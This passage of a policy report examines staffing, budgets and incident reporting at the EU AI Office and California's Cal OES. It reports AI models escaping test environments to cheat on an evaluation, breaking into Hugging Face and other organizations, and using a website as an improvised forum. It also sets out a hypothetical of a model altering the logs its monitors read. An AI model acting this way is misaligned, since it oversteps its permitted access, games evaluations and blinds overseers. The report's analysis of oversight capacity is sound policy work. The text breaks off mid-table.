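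After more than 100 days, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* compared this with the UK's institute, which in less than three months had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies. The United States had appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, head of AI safety at its institute in about the same time.

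Both posts were still vacant when model providers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025. The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to lead the safety unit that December, about 18 months after the Office opened (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). His two decades of experience in digital policy should help him deal with the rest of the Commission, but the unit's researchers and the scientific adviser will have to provide the technical leadership.

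Filling the adviser's post took even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that the post was still vacant. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford. According to the advertisement, the adviser is responsible for the scientific approach to general-purpose AI throughout the Office, with a focus on testing models alongside the safety unit.

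Abate studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, with applications to autonomous machines and AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His expertise seems well suited to deciding how much a limited set of tests can prove about a model, which is one of the main problems in comparing companies. But he arrived only as enforcement began, so the Office had no lead scientist to settle how it would compare companies' results during the first year they had to comply with the Act. The safety unit's researchers may have begun that work themselves.

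### Money and the posts planned for 2027

In February 2024 the Commission told the member states' diplomats that it wasn't counting on additional financing for the Office in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027, according to Euronews. The Office would fall under DG CONNECT's management plan, so it had to compete with the department's other work.

The best-known figure for the Office's funding is €46.5 million, which came from the Centre for Future Generations and was published by Transformer. The article doesn't state how many years this covers or how much of it pays for supervising models, so the figure is a poor guide to what the Office can spend on analysts or on computing power for its own tests.

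Several numbers describe the next round of hiring, and they probably overlap:

- MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more staff, to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision;
- Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies;
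- the European Commission estimated in the same month that about 40 contract posts would become available in the safety and regulation units during 2027.

Adding these figures together would almost certainly count some posts more than once. The estimate of 40 is the most useful because the employer made it and said when the jobs should exist. It also shows that the extra staff in Fortune's article were unlikely to be at work when the Office's new powers began.

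Even the 40 hires are uncertain, because the Commission made them subject to the EU's 2027 budget and its 2028 to 2034 long-term budget, and reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. First contracts last a year, so anyone who starts in 2027 would need money from the new long-term budget to stay. If all 40 arrive and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

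Some of the newcomers may handle the supervisory duties that the Digital Omnibus amendment gave the Office in July 2026, rather than work on advanced models. Before the amendment passed, Christoph (2026) argued in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these duties would worsen an existing staff shortage. The 53 posts in MLex's report were for centralizing enforcement of this kind. The Commission's call doesn't divide its 40 posts between units, or between engineers, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. If most of these posts go to the new duties, the two units could grow by more than half without gaining much ability to compare frontier models.

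Salaries seem a smaller obstacle to hiring than getting posts approved and finding eligible people to fill them. At the pay Transformer reported, 40 more people would cost between $2.2 million and $4.8 million a year, before allowances, pensions and equipment, and 120 more would cost between $6.6 million and $14.4 million. An AI company paying engineers $1 million each could employ only 14 of them for $14.4 million.

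### Would 160 people be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain concluded that the Office's planned staff and budget were inadequate for the enforcement it would have to do. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later called for the same number in an open letter to the Commission, as the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported in September. The site gave the starting point as 36 officials, so the letter asked for more than four times as many.

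Voss had asked for even more staff, arguing in December 2024 that the safety and regulation units together needed at least 200 people, Transformer reported. His target covers a wider group than Pour Demain's, since the regulation unit also enforces rules on other kinds of AI. The Commission's plan would bring the two units to a little over half that number.

Cross-company analysis alone would need far fewer than 160 people. In the earlier hypothetical example, reading 30 model reports, handling 20 incidents and repeating the tests behind ten reports took about eight full-time equivalents, a fifth of a 40-person safety unit. If companies instead sent 60 reports a year and the Office repeated the main tests behind every one, at the same hours per task, reading the reports and handling the incidents would take 5 full-time equivalents and the tests 32.4. The total of about 37 would occupy nearly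 the whole unit, but is less than a quarter of 160.

The case for 160 staff must therefore rest mostly on the Office's other work. Investigating three companies at once, with six safety staff on each case, would take 18 people, or nearly half the current unit. Officials also have to decide which models carry systemic risk, design their own tests and answer companies' questions. These jobs are harder to postpone than comparing reports. A larger unit could more easily reserve a few people for comparing reports, though a manager could do that now by assigning a team of five and accepting that other work will take longer.

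AI Founders expected 36 officials to enforce the law only selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and expected enforcement to become systematic with about half the requested 160. This may be too pessimistic about the smaller team, since the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But political pressure for more staff continued. Voss said that autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk. By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

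Reaching 160 by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 120 people to the safety unit in four years, or 30 a year. The whole Office has grown by about 40 a year, so three-quarters of its usual growth would have to go to supervising models. The unit would also have to keep hiring to stay at 160. If everyone were a contract agent and stayed the full six years, about 27 would leave each year, as many as the Commission recruited in its first two rounds for technology specialists. A smaller number of permanent posts for the hardest specialisms might do more for cross-company analysis than a larger number of temporary ones.

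### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's institute is much larger than the AI Office's safety unit. According to Transformer, the institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The EU's safety unit had 21 to 40 technical staff in summer 2026. The institute also began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million reported for the AI Office.

Some of the difference comes from choices the EU could copy. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and can pay more than the normal civil service rate. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The Commission can't easily do the same for one unit while its general staff rules require EU citizenship and fix pay scales.

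Comparing headcounts still exaggerates the institute's advantage for this task. Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act when Transformer made the comparison, so the institute had no legal right to the documents that the AI Office can demand. But the institute does not have to enforce a law, and Uuk pointed out that many of its staff may be able to work on advanced models full-time. The AI Office both recruits from the institute and competes with it for staff. Grosse-Holz moved from the institute to the Office, and at least two of the Office's staff went the other way in 2025.

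## How the AI Office works through what companies send

The AI Office has said much more about what it asks companies than about what it does with their answers. Since August 2026 it has sent formal requests for information to dozens of AI companies, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of models that broke into other organizations' computers, and briefed outside advisers on incidents across the field. The briefing is the clearest public sign that someone at the Office is looking at incidents across companies.

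### From a filing to a formal question

Little is public about who at the AI Office reads companies' safety frameworks and model reports. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that, under the Office's privacy statement, Units A.2 and A.3 are responsible for the data in complaints about model providers. These units, probably the regulation unit and the AI Safety unit, probably read companies' filings too, since the complaints concern the same articles of the AI Act.

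How the units divide the reading matters a lot for cross-company analysis. An official who follows one company will get to know it well but may never see how a rival handles the same danger. If a cyberattack specialist reads the part on cyberattacks in every model report, comparing companies takes little extra work. The Office plans to hire operations staff to keep track of each company, which suggests that it organizes at least some of the work by company.

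When a document leaves something out, the Office seems to ask informally first. Before August 2026 it had few other options, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found its approach very cooperative. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily after their models' break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

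If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing to answer is an offence in itself, so the Commission doesn't first have to prove that a model was unsafe.

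According to the law firm CMS, a draft regulation from March 2026 would let the Commission demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure if the Office decides to test the model itself. With the weights, testers could study how the model behaves without some of its safeguards, which a company's ordinary API rarely allows.

Before August, access depended on companies' goodwill. Stan reported that the Commission waited months for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

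Nothing public indicates how the Office would choose which models to test, or that it has yet used its formal power to test any. Asked about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, a Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

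### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. That date fits Euractiv's report two days later, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

Other accounts give later dates. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at a briefing on 1 September. Both could be describing later confirmations. But Nair's *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (2026) reports that the Office issued the requests on 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because Euractiv had already published Virkkunen's remarks by then.

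The number of recipients is less certain. Huxiu and Nair describe requests to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, uses "more than 30" only for the companies that received questions about copyright. She didn't name or count the companies that received safety questions, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Few companies make such models, so the safety questions probably went to far fewer than 30.

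The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

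The Office sent its copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. These companies are a poor sample of the industry because the Office picked ones that already looked non-compliant. It would be unsurprising if most of them were breaking the copyright rules.

Mätzler describes the requests from the recipients' side. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties under Article 55. These questions are probably the safety track that Virkkunen described, in which case some frontier developers may have had to answer on both subjects.

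### Whether the answers can be compared

Asking several companies the same questions at the same time avoids some of the worst problems with comparing their reports. Suppose the Office asks eight developers how many days outside testers spent with each new model before its release, and whether the testers could test it without safeguards. The developers' model reports might each cover this differently or leave it out. Answers to the same questions fit into one table, where an empty cell shows that a company didn't answer. Companies also have a reason to answer carefully, because they could be fined for misleading answers.

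It isn't publicly known whether every recipient got the same safety questions, and some important developers may have got none. If the Commission skipped companies because it already knew them well, much of what it knows about them is presumably in meeting notes and emails. Officials could try to fill in the table from those, but sending these companies the questions too would be simpler and more reliable.

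The Office would also have to define its terms, since one company might count every day testers had access to the model and another only the days they ran tests. Trying the questions on two or three companies first would expose such differences.

The answers would still be the companies' own accounts. According to Uuk, three non-profit groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups said the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. A common questionnaire helps a little with checking, because an implausible answer stands out beside seven others, but it won't expose a mistake that all eight companies make.

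One round of questions also can't show whether security is getting better or worse. The Office would have to repeat some questions unchanged, perhaps every year, and record which models each round covered. Its full powers do not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. An average across all models could therefore shift in 2027 simply because older models had joined the sample.

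### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office also receives information that companies didn't choose to send. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presented three reporting channels together when enforcement began. Two of them appeared around the start of August 2026, but the third, a whistleblower tool, launched in late November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

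| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organization | AI systems that the Office supervises directly | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees and contractors | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models or of systems the Office supervises | Yes, if the person wishes |

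The complaint tool will probably add the least to the study of frontier risk. PPC Land reported that the tool's instructions exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. People therefore can't use it to complain that a company tested its model badly. A complaint about a chatbot could still reveal a fault in the underlying model if an official recognizes the connection and passes the complaint on.

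The complaints channel for downstream providers covers relevant subjects, including incident reporting, cybersecurity and safety testing. A company that builds products on several developers' models might notice the same weakness in more than one. To complain, it emails a signed form with a reasoned explanation and, ideally, evidence, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

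Many companies will hesitate to complain. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but the model's provider can get access to the file to defend itself, as PPC Land pointed out. A small company that depends on one supplier's model has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Complaints may therefore come mostly from companies that can easily switch suppliers or have already fallen out with one. If so, the number of complaints about each developer would be a bad measure of how safe its models are.

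The whistleblower tool looks the most useful of the three. It gives each person a secure inbox, where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's identity. An employee could report an incident that never appeared in a filing, or reveal that a test described as independent was run by the company's own staff. After one such tip, the Office could also ask every other developer about the same practice.

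### What the Office knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Stan reported that they did this to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

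Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He called on the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv doesn't say when, so it isn't clear whether the Office heard before the public. Benifei could be right even if OpenAI met its deadline, because the Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and a company can publish a blog post before then.

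The Commission doesn't appear to have answered Benifei directly. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). This advice to companies didn't address how quickly the Office itself learns of incidents.

Two incidents that OpenAI didn't report are a more serious sign of weakness. In September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' more serious claims. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

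A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. The spokesperson said this four months after the agents' activity and a week after the researchers published their account. Earlier in September, the Commission had warned the industry to take incident reporting seriously.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

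Unequal reporting makes it much harder to compare companies. The Office's incident reports would include only one of these three OpenAI incidents. If a rival had the same three and reported them all, it would appear to have three times as many incidents. Analysts could partly correct for this by recording every incident they learn about, including from news stories and whistleblowers, and noting whether the company reported it. This would also show which companies interpret the rules most narrowly.

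The law may exclude some of the most important incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers both companies' break-ins. But the Commission seems to be considering the argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, according to Stanciuc's summary of what people told Bloomberg. If the lawyers are right, the Office would be least able to demand information about models that companies are still testing, which often include their most capable ones.

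The Office connected the Hugging Face break-in with incidents at another developer. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent formal questions to both companies by 9 October. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

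That last question is about the whole industry, but the answers would be more informative if every frontier developer had to give one. Huxiu's article also describes Muse Spark, a Meta model, breaking out during testing. It isn't public whether Meta received the same questions.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor new models and how far AI can improve itself. According to Uuk, five weeks later the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

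This review comes close to cross-company analysis, though the Office could have written it mostly from news stories and published research. Confidential filings would have added to it only if they covered incidents or test results that weren't public, and no public evidence shows whether they did.

### Whether enforcement helps or gets in the way

Enforcement has already helped the Office get information. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered proved inadequate, and by December both companies had replied to formal questions. An office that only did research could have asked the same questions, but it would have had to accept whatever the companies sent.

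Requests for information also take little staff time. If a safety questionnaire with 20 questions goes to ten companies, and officials spend two hours checking and coding each answer, the work takes 400 hours, or a quarter of one person's working year. The copyright questions went to more companies, but lawyers can handle most of the answers, so this work need not take much time from the specialists who study dangerous capabilities.

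Formal investigations take far more work. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and might begin that month or in January. With six people on each case, as in the earlier example, the two investigations would take 19,200 hours over a year, 48 times as many as the questionnaire. The real teams might be smaller, but even two people per case would take 16 times as many.

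Investigators also look for different things than analysts studying the industry. To fine a company, investigators have to show that it broke a particular rule, so they may spend months establishing who approved a test and what the company knew. An analyst would care more about whether other companies use the same kind of test environment. Once a fine is likely, companies will probably have lawyers check every answer, and engineers may stop mentioning minor problems in informal calls. This could make it harder to learn about near misses.

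Requests for information therefore probably help cross-company analysis more than they hinder it, but long investigations could easily occupy the staff who would do that analysis. The Office could reduce this problem by having two or three technical staff who aren't on either case read both companies' replies. If they found that the same weakness in a test environment had contributed to both companies' break-ins, the Office could ask other developers about it within weeks, without waiting for either investigation to end.

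## Cal OES's staff and budget for AI work

Cal OES has two positions and $618,000 a year to carry out SB 53. Two staff probably have enough time to read what developers send, as long as developers report few incidents, but they can't cover the range of expertise the filings require. Most of the other money California has budgeted for related AI laws pays for different work.

### Two positions out of 1,914

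The Governor's proposed budget for the fiscal year starting in July 2026 included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Most of the money, $2.4 billion, was for special programs and grants, including disaster funding. Emergency management had $271 million and 533 positions, and public safety communications had $306 million and 257 positions.

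The proposal also included $618,000 and two positions for SB 53. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists the same amounts in the final deal between legislative leaders and the Governor, which they announced on 26 June, three days before the planned vote. The funding continues every year.

The SB 53 money is about 0.02% of Cal OES's $3 billion budget, though this understates its size because much of that budget is grant money. It is still only 0.13% of the $484 million that Cal OES was due to get from the General Fund, the state's main account, which also pays for the SB 53 work.

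The state funded SB 53 like Cal OES's other small new mandates, not as a new regulatory program. The same deal gives Cal OES $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing household pets in evacuations, for which the Governor had requested three positions. It also provides $750,000 for tracking misinformation and planning for problems around the November 2026 election.

Both budget documents say the money is for setting up a way to report incidents and a way to submit internal-use summaries confidentially. The Assembly's report also mentions the annual report to the Legislature. Neither document mentions comparing companies, gives job titles for the two posts, or divides the $618,000 between salaries, consultants and IT.

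The budget requests for other laws give a rough idea of how the money splits between staff and other costs. The three pet-evacuation positions cost about $223,000 each, including any overheads in the request. Two positions for an AI cybersecurity project cost about $232,000 each in their second year. If the SB 53 staff cost about the same, Cal OES has roughly $150,000 to $175,000 a year left for everything else. At an assumed $300 an hour, $150,000 would buy 500 hours from an outside expert, less than a third of a working year.

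The sum also stays the same each year. A large software project would normally cost more at the start, so Cal OES probably planned to set up its reporting portal cheaply or with tools it already had.

This funding only began in July 2026, so existing staff presumably did the work during SB 53's first six months. The first annual report on incidents is due by 1 January 2027, according to the Assembly's report, so anyone Cal OES hired with the new money would have had less than six months to prepare it.

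### How far two people's time would stretch

Two full-time staff have about 3,200 working hours a year between them. In the earlier hypothetical, ten developers' 40 internal-use summaries took 600 hours to read, and each incident took 40 hours. If they did nothing else, two staff could read all the summaries and handle about 65 incidents a year.

They will certainly also have to keep the confidential files secure, answer developers' questions, sort reports from the public and draft the annual report. If this takes half their time, they can handle the summaries and 25 incidents, five more than the 20 in the example. Public reports could easily use up that margin. If 1,000 people wrote in and each message took half an hour, that would take 500 hours, as much time as 12 incidents.

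The two staff members would still have time for some cross-company work. If each spent one 36-hour week per quarter comparing the latest summaries, this would take 288 hours a year, or 9% of their combined time. They might notice, for example, that one company has stopped discussing a danger that the others still treat as serious. Cal OES could do this without a larger budget if a manager made it part of their job.

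Knowing which differences matter is harder. Even the AI Office's much larger safety unit may have too few experts in some of the subjects involved, so Cal OES will need outside experts for most serious reports, however good its two hires are.

Michael Chen may be one of the people working on this. A report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists Chen as a contributor who is now at Cal OES, but that doesn't establish what Chen's job is or whether the SB 53 money pays for it. On a team of two, one person who already knows the companies' safety practices would make a big difference, but the agency would lose much of its expertise if that person left.

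### Why earlier estimates were higher

While the bill was pending, lawmakers heard that the work might cost several times as much. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September floor analysis, cites an Assembly Appropriations Committee estimate that Cal OES's ongoing costs "may be in the low millions of dollars annually". The committee expected the cost to depend mostly on how many staff the agency needed, and thought there might also be significant one-time IT costs.

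If the committee had $2 million in mind, that would pay for six positions at the SB 53 budget's rate of $309,000 each. The six could include a biologist, a security engineer and a statistician, leaving three people to manage the filings.

The "low millions" figure seems to have been a rough estimate by committee staff. Cal OES only took over the reporting work in late amendments, and the Governor's administration told Senate budget staff that the earlier fiscal analysis therefore didn't include the agency's costs. The gap between the estimate and $618,000 isn't evidence that anyone cut a larger request.

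An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The Department of Justice expected that version to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This would cover outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department warned that it would need new money to carry out the law.

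The two jobs overlap but are far from identical:

| Task | Justice, under the July 2025 version | Cal OES, under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and review incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Receive confidential internal-use summaries | No; developers would have published their assessments | Yes |
| Write an annual report on incidents | Yes, also covering whistleblowers and audits | Yes, on incidents only |
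| Receive summaries of independent audits | Yes, once audits began in 2030 | No |
| Investigate and sue companies | Yes | No |

Justice's eight positions are therefore a poor measure of what Cal OES needs. Justice lost the job of reviewing incident reports, but the final budget still gave it eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53, falling to $2.1 million a year, according to the Assembly Budget Committee. This suggests that the original estimate was probably mostly for enforcement, with only a small part for reviewing reports.

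California is spending about three and a half times as much on the department that can sue over SB 53 as on the agency that reads the filings. Some of the difference is reasonable, because lawsuits against large companies are expensive. But the Attorney General could choose good cases more easily if Cal OES had enough specialists to recognize a misleading report.

The late amendments also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, so Cal OES should receive fewer reports than under the earlier text. Two positions may be sensible for a year with few or no incidents. But the Governor proposed that number before several alarming events, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. By September, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was citing several apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, as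 well as AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures.

### Other AI money in the state budget

Several other sums are easy to confuse with Cal OES's funding for SB 53. Some go to other departments, and others pay for Cal OES's cybersecurity work.

| Recipient | Purpose | Positions | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53: incident reports and summaries | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 | In the final deal |
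| Department of Justice | SB 53: enforcement and related work | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million | In the final deal |
| Department of Technology | SB 53: yearly review of definitions | 1 | $360,000, plus the cost of the position | Cost of the position | Requested; Senate staff backed it in April 2026 |
| Cal OES | AB 979: AI cybersecurity playbook | 2 | $717,000 | $463,000 | Money in the final deal |
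| Department of Technology | AB 979: help with the playbook | 1 temporary | $408,000 | $286,000 | Requested; Senate staff backed it in April 2026 |

The Department of Technology asked for an Information Technology Manager II and $360,000 in one-time funding for temporary staff or consultants, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). The manager would be the main contact with Cal OES and the Attorney General on SB 53.

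In its request, the department included more than the yearly review of definitions that SB 53 requires. It also listed technical assessments of the risks that frontier models pose to California and its residents, and regular consultation with researchers and industry. If the department does all this, Cal OES could use the results as background for its own reading. The department's manager has no automatic right to see the confidential summaries, though, so somebody at Cal OES would have to relate the department's results to them.

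AB 979 is a separate law about sharing information on cyber threats. According to the text from Counsel Stack, it requires Cal-CSIC to write a "playbook" by 1 January 2027 that includes mandatory ways for the state's AI contractors and vendors to report vulnerabilities in what they sell to the state. A frontier developer that sells to the state might therefore have to report a flaw well below SB 53's threshold for an incident. That could give Cal OES reports of a few of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but only for products the state buys.

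In August 2025, the California Legislature (2025) estimated that the playbook would cost Cal OES about $713,000 in the first year and $463,000 a year after that until it was finished. This included two temporary staff with technical AI expertise. The final deal has nearly the same amounts, $717,000 and then $463,000.

These two people could be useful to the SB 53 team, since they would work in the same agency and know how AI systems fail. Under the two laws together, Cal OES has $1.3 million and four positions for this work in 2026–27. But the deal funds the playbook for only two years, and the playbook staff have their own deadline on the day the first SB 53 report is due. A manager would also have to give them a formal role before they could read the restricted internal-use summaries.

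In August 2026, Governor Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC. It will look for vulnerabilities, protect networks, respond to incidents and extend AI-based defenses to local governments, according to the Escalon Times' *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*. The article gives no budget or staff numbers. The program could bring more AI specialists into the center, but their job will be to defend California's computer systems, so they may have little time to study whether five developers' safety tests are comparable.

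### The center that hosts the AI work

The reporting instructions for SB 53 are on Cal-CSIC's web page, so the two new staff probably work in or closely with the center. It is the obvious place for them to get help from colleagues. Cal OES leads the center, with the state's Department of Technology, Military Department and Highway Patrol as core partners. State law also lists the University of California, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security as members.

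The center is small, and published figures for its staff and budget differ. It started with 24 positions and three years of funding in 2020–21. For 2023–24, Cal OES and its partners requested $28.7 million a year, 17 new positions and the continuation of 23 earlier ones. The trade publication Industry Insider reported $23.2 million and 14 positions for the same year. A later report to lawmakers, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), also gives 14 new positions, so 14 is probably correct. If those were added to the 23, the center had about 37 permanent positions across four departments before the AI laws.

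Between July 2023 and June 2024, the center's intelligence team issued 111 advisories on cyber threats and often worked beyond normal hours to meet requests. Cal OES estimated that existing requirements to analyse threats from generative AI alone would require a 200% increase in output. Tripling the team's output would take many new staff or very good automation.

Cities and water companies that lose federal help are also likely to ask Cal-CSIC for more help. Federal funding for the network that monitors cyber threats for state and local governments ended in late 2025, and the proposed federal budget for 2027 would cut about $707 million from the US cybersecurity agency.

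The center could still help with some filings. Its forensics lab and staff who investigate break-ins could help judge a developer's account of how thieves stole model weights. It has also built a tracker that combines records of cyber incidents from several sources, and by early 2025 it was developing a case management system. Adapting these tools would be much cheaper than buying new ones. The center can call in more people through the Military Department when an incident is too big for it, but they would mostly help with cyberattacks. These resources don't give Cal OES expertise in biology or in testing whether a model is deceptive.

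The two SB 53 positions are few compared with the staff requested for an earlier reporting law, AB 2355, which has schools report cyberattacks to Cal-CSIC. Cal OES and two partners requested 17 positions for 2023–24 to carry it out. Seven were for Cal OES, at $3.4 million in the first year and about $2 million in each of the next three. California has far more schools than frontier developers, so the number of reports probably explains some of the difference. But a summary of catastrophic risk is much harder to understand than a report of a school's stolen passwords.

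### Turnover, disasters and new leadership

Cal OES named only one risk, its workforce, in its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), a review of the agency's internal controls. About 11% of staff were within five years of being eligible to retire, and nearly 38% were 50 or older. The agency expected more people to leave voluntarily and warned that it could lose valuable knowledge.

Retirement matters less for the two new posts than for the managers and IT staff who support them. Resignation is a bigger risk, because AI companies can pay far more than the state and one departure would halve the team. Replacing someone could take months. In the April agenda, the Department of Technology planned to advertise five unrelated posts by August 2026, finish selecting candidates by January 2027 and have the team fully working in April 2027. If one of Cal OES's two AI positions were empty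 for five months, the agency would lose about 670 hours of work, which is more than the example allows for reading a full year of summaries.

Cal OES has begun recruiting by messaging candidates on LinkedIn, running webinars on how to get a state job and visiting career fairs at local universities. These efforts should help fill ordinary vacancies, but they seem less likely to reach the few people who have tested frontier models, most of whom would need to hear from somebody they know in the field.

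Disasters could also take staff away from AI work. According to the 2025 report, disaster activations and extra work from vacancies could strain staffing further. If the two AI staff each spent six 36-hour weeks helping with a major wildfire, they would lose 432 hours between them, or more than an eighth of their combined working year. The agency could avoid this by exempting them from emergency duty, which would barely affect its wildfire response.

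The agency's leadership has also changed quickly. Nancy Ward was director in December 2025, Christina Curry was acting director by March 2026, and Caroline Thomas Jacobs was director by August. The Governor appoints the director, and California will have a new governor in January 2027, just as the first annual report on AI incidents is due. The new governor will also face a projected operating deficit of $8.4 billion for 2029–30. Cutting $618,000 would barely reduce that deficit, and adding four specialists at the same cost per position would cost only about $1.2 million a year.

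## How Cal OES handles reports, and proposals to change the system

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 doesn't define "review", and the agency hasn't published its procedure or the number of reports it has received. In November 2026, a think tank and another state agency each proposed changes. The state agency's proposals would give California much better information about frontier AI, but probably more than two people could handle.

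### What a report contains

Cal OES takes reports through a secure portal linked from a web page. Developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries there, and members of the public can report incidents. For more information, the page refers readers to the text of the law. It doesn't offer a template for the summaries or explain how a developer should decide whether a model's deception has "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Cal OES doesn't appear to have published any regulation or guidance on SB 53.

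A hypothetical incident shows how much an analyst could learn from the four items that the law requires. Suppose a developer discovers on 3 March 2027 that, since January, a model it uses to write software has been altering the logs that its monitoring tools read.

| Required item | What the developer writes | What an analyst still wouldn't know |
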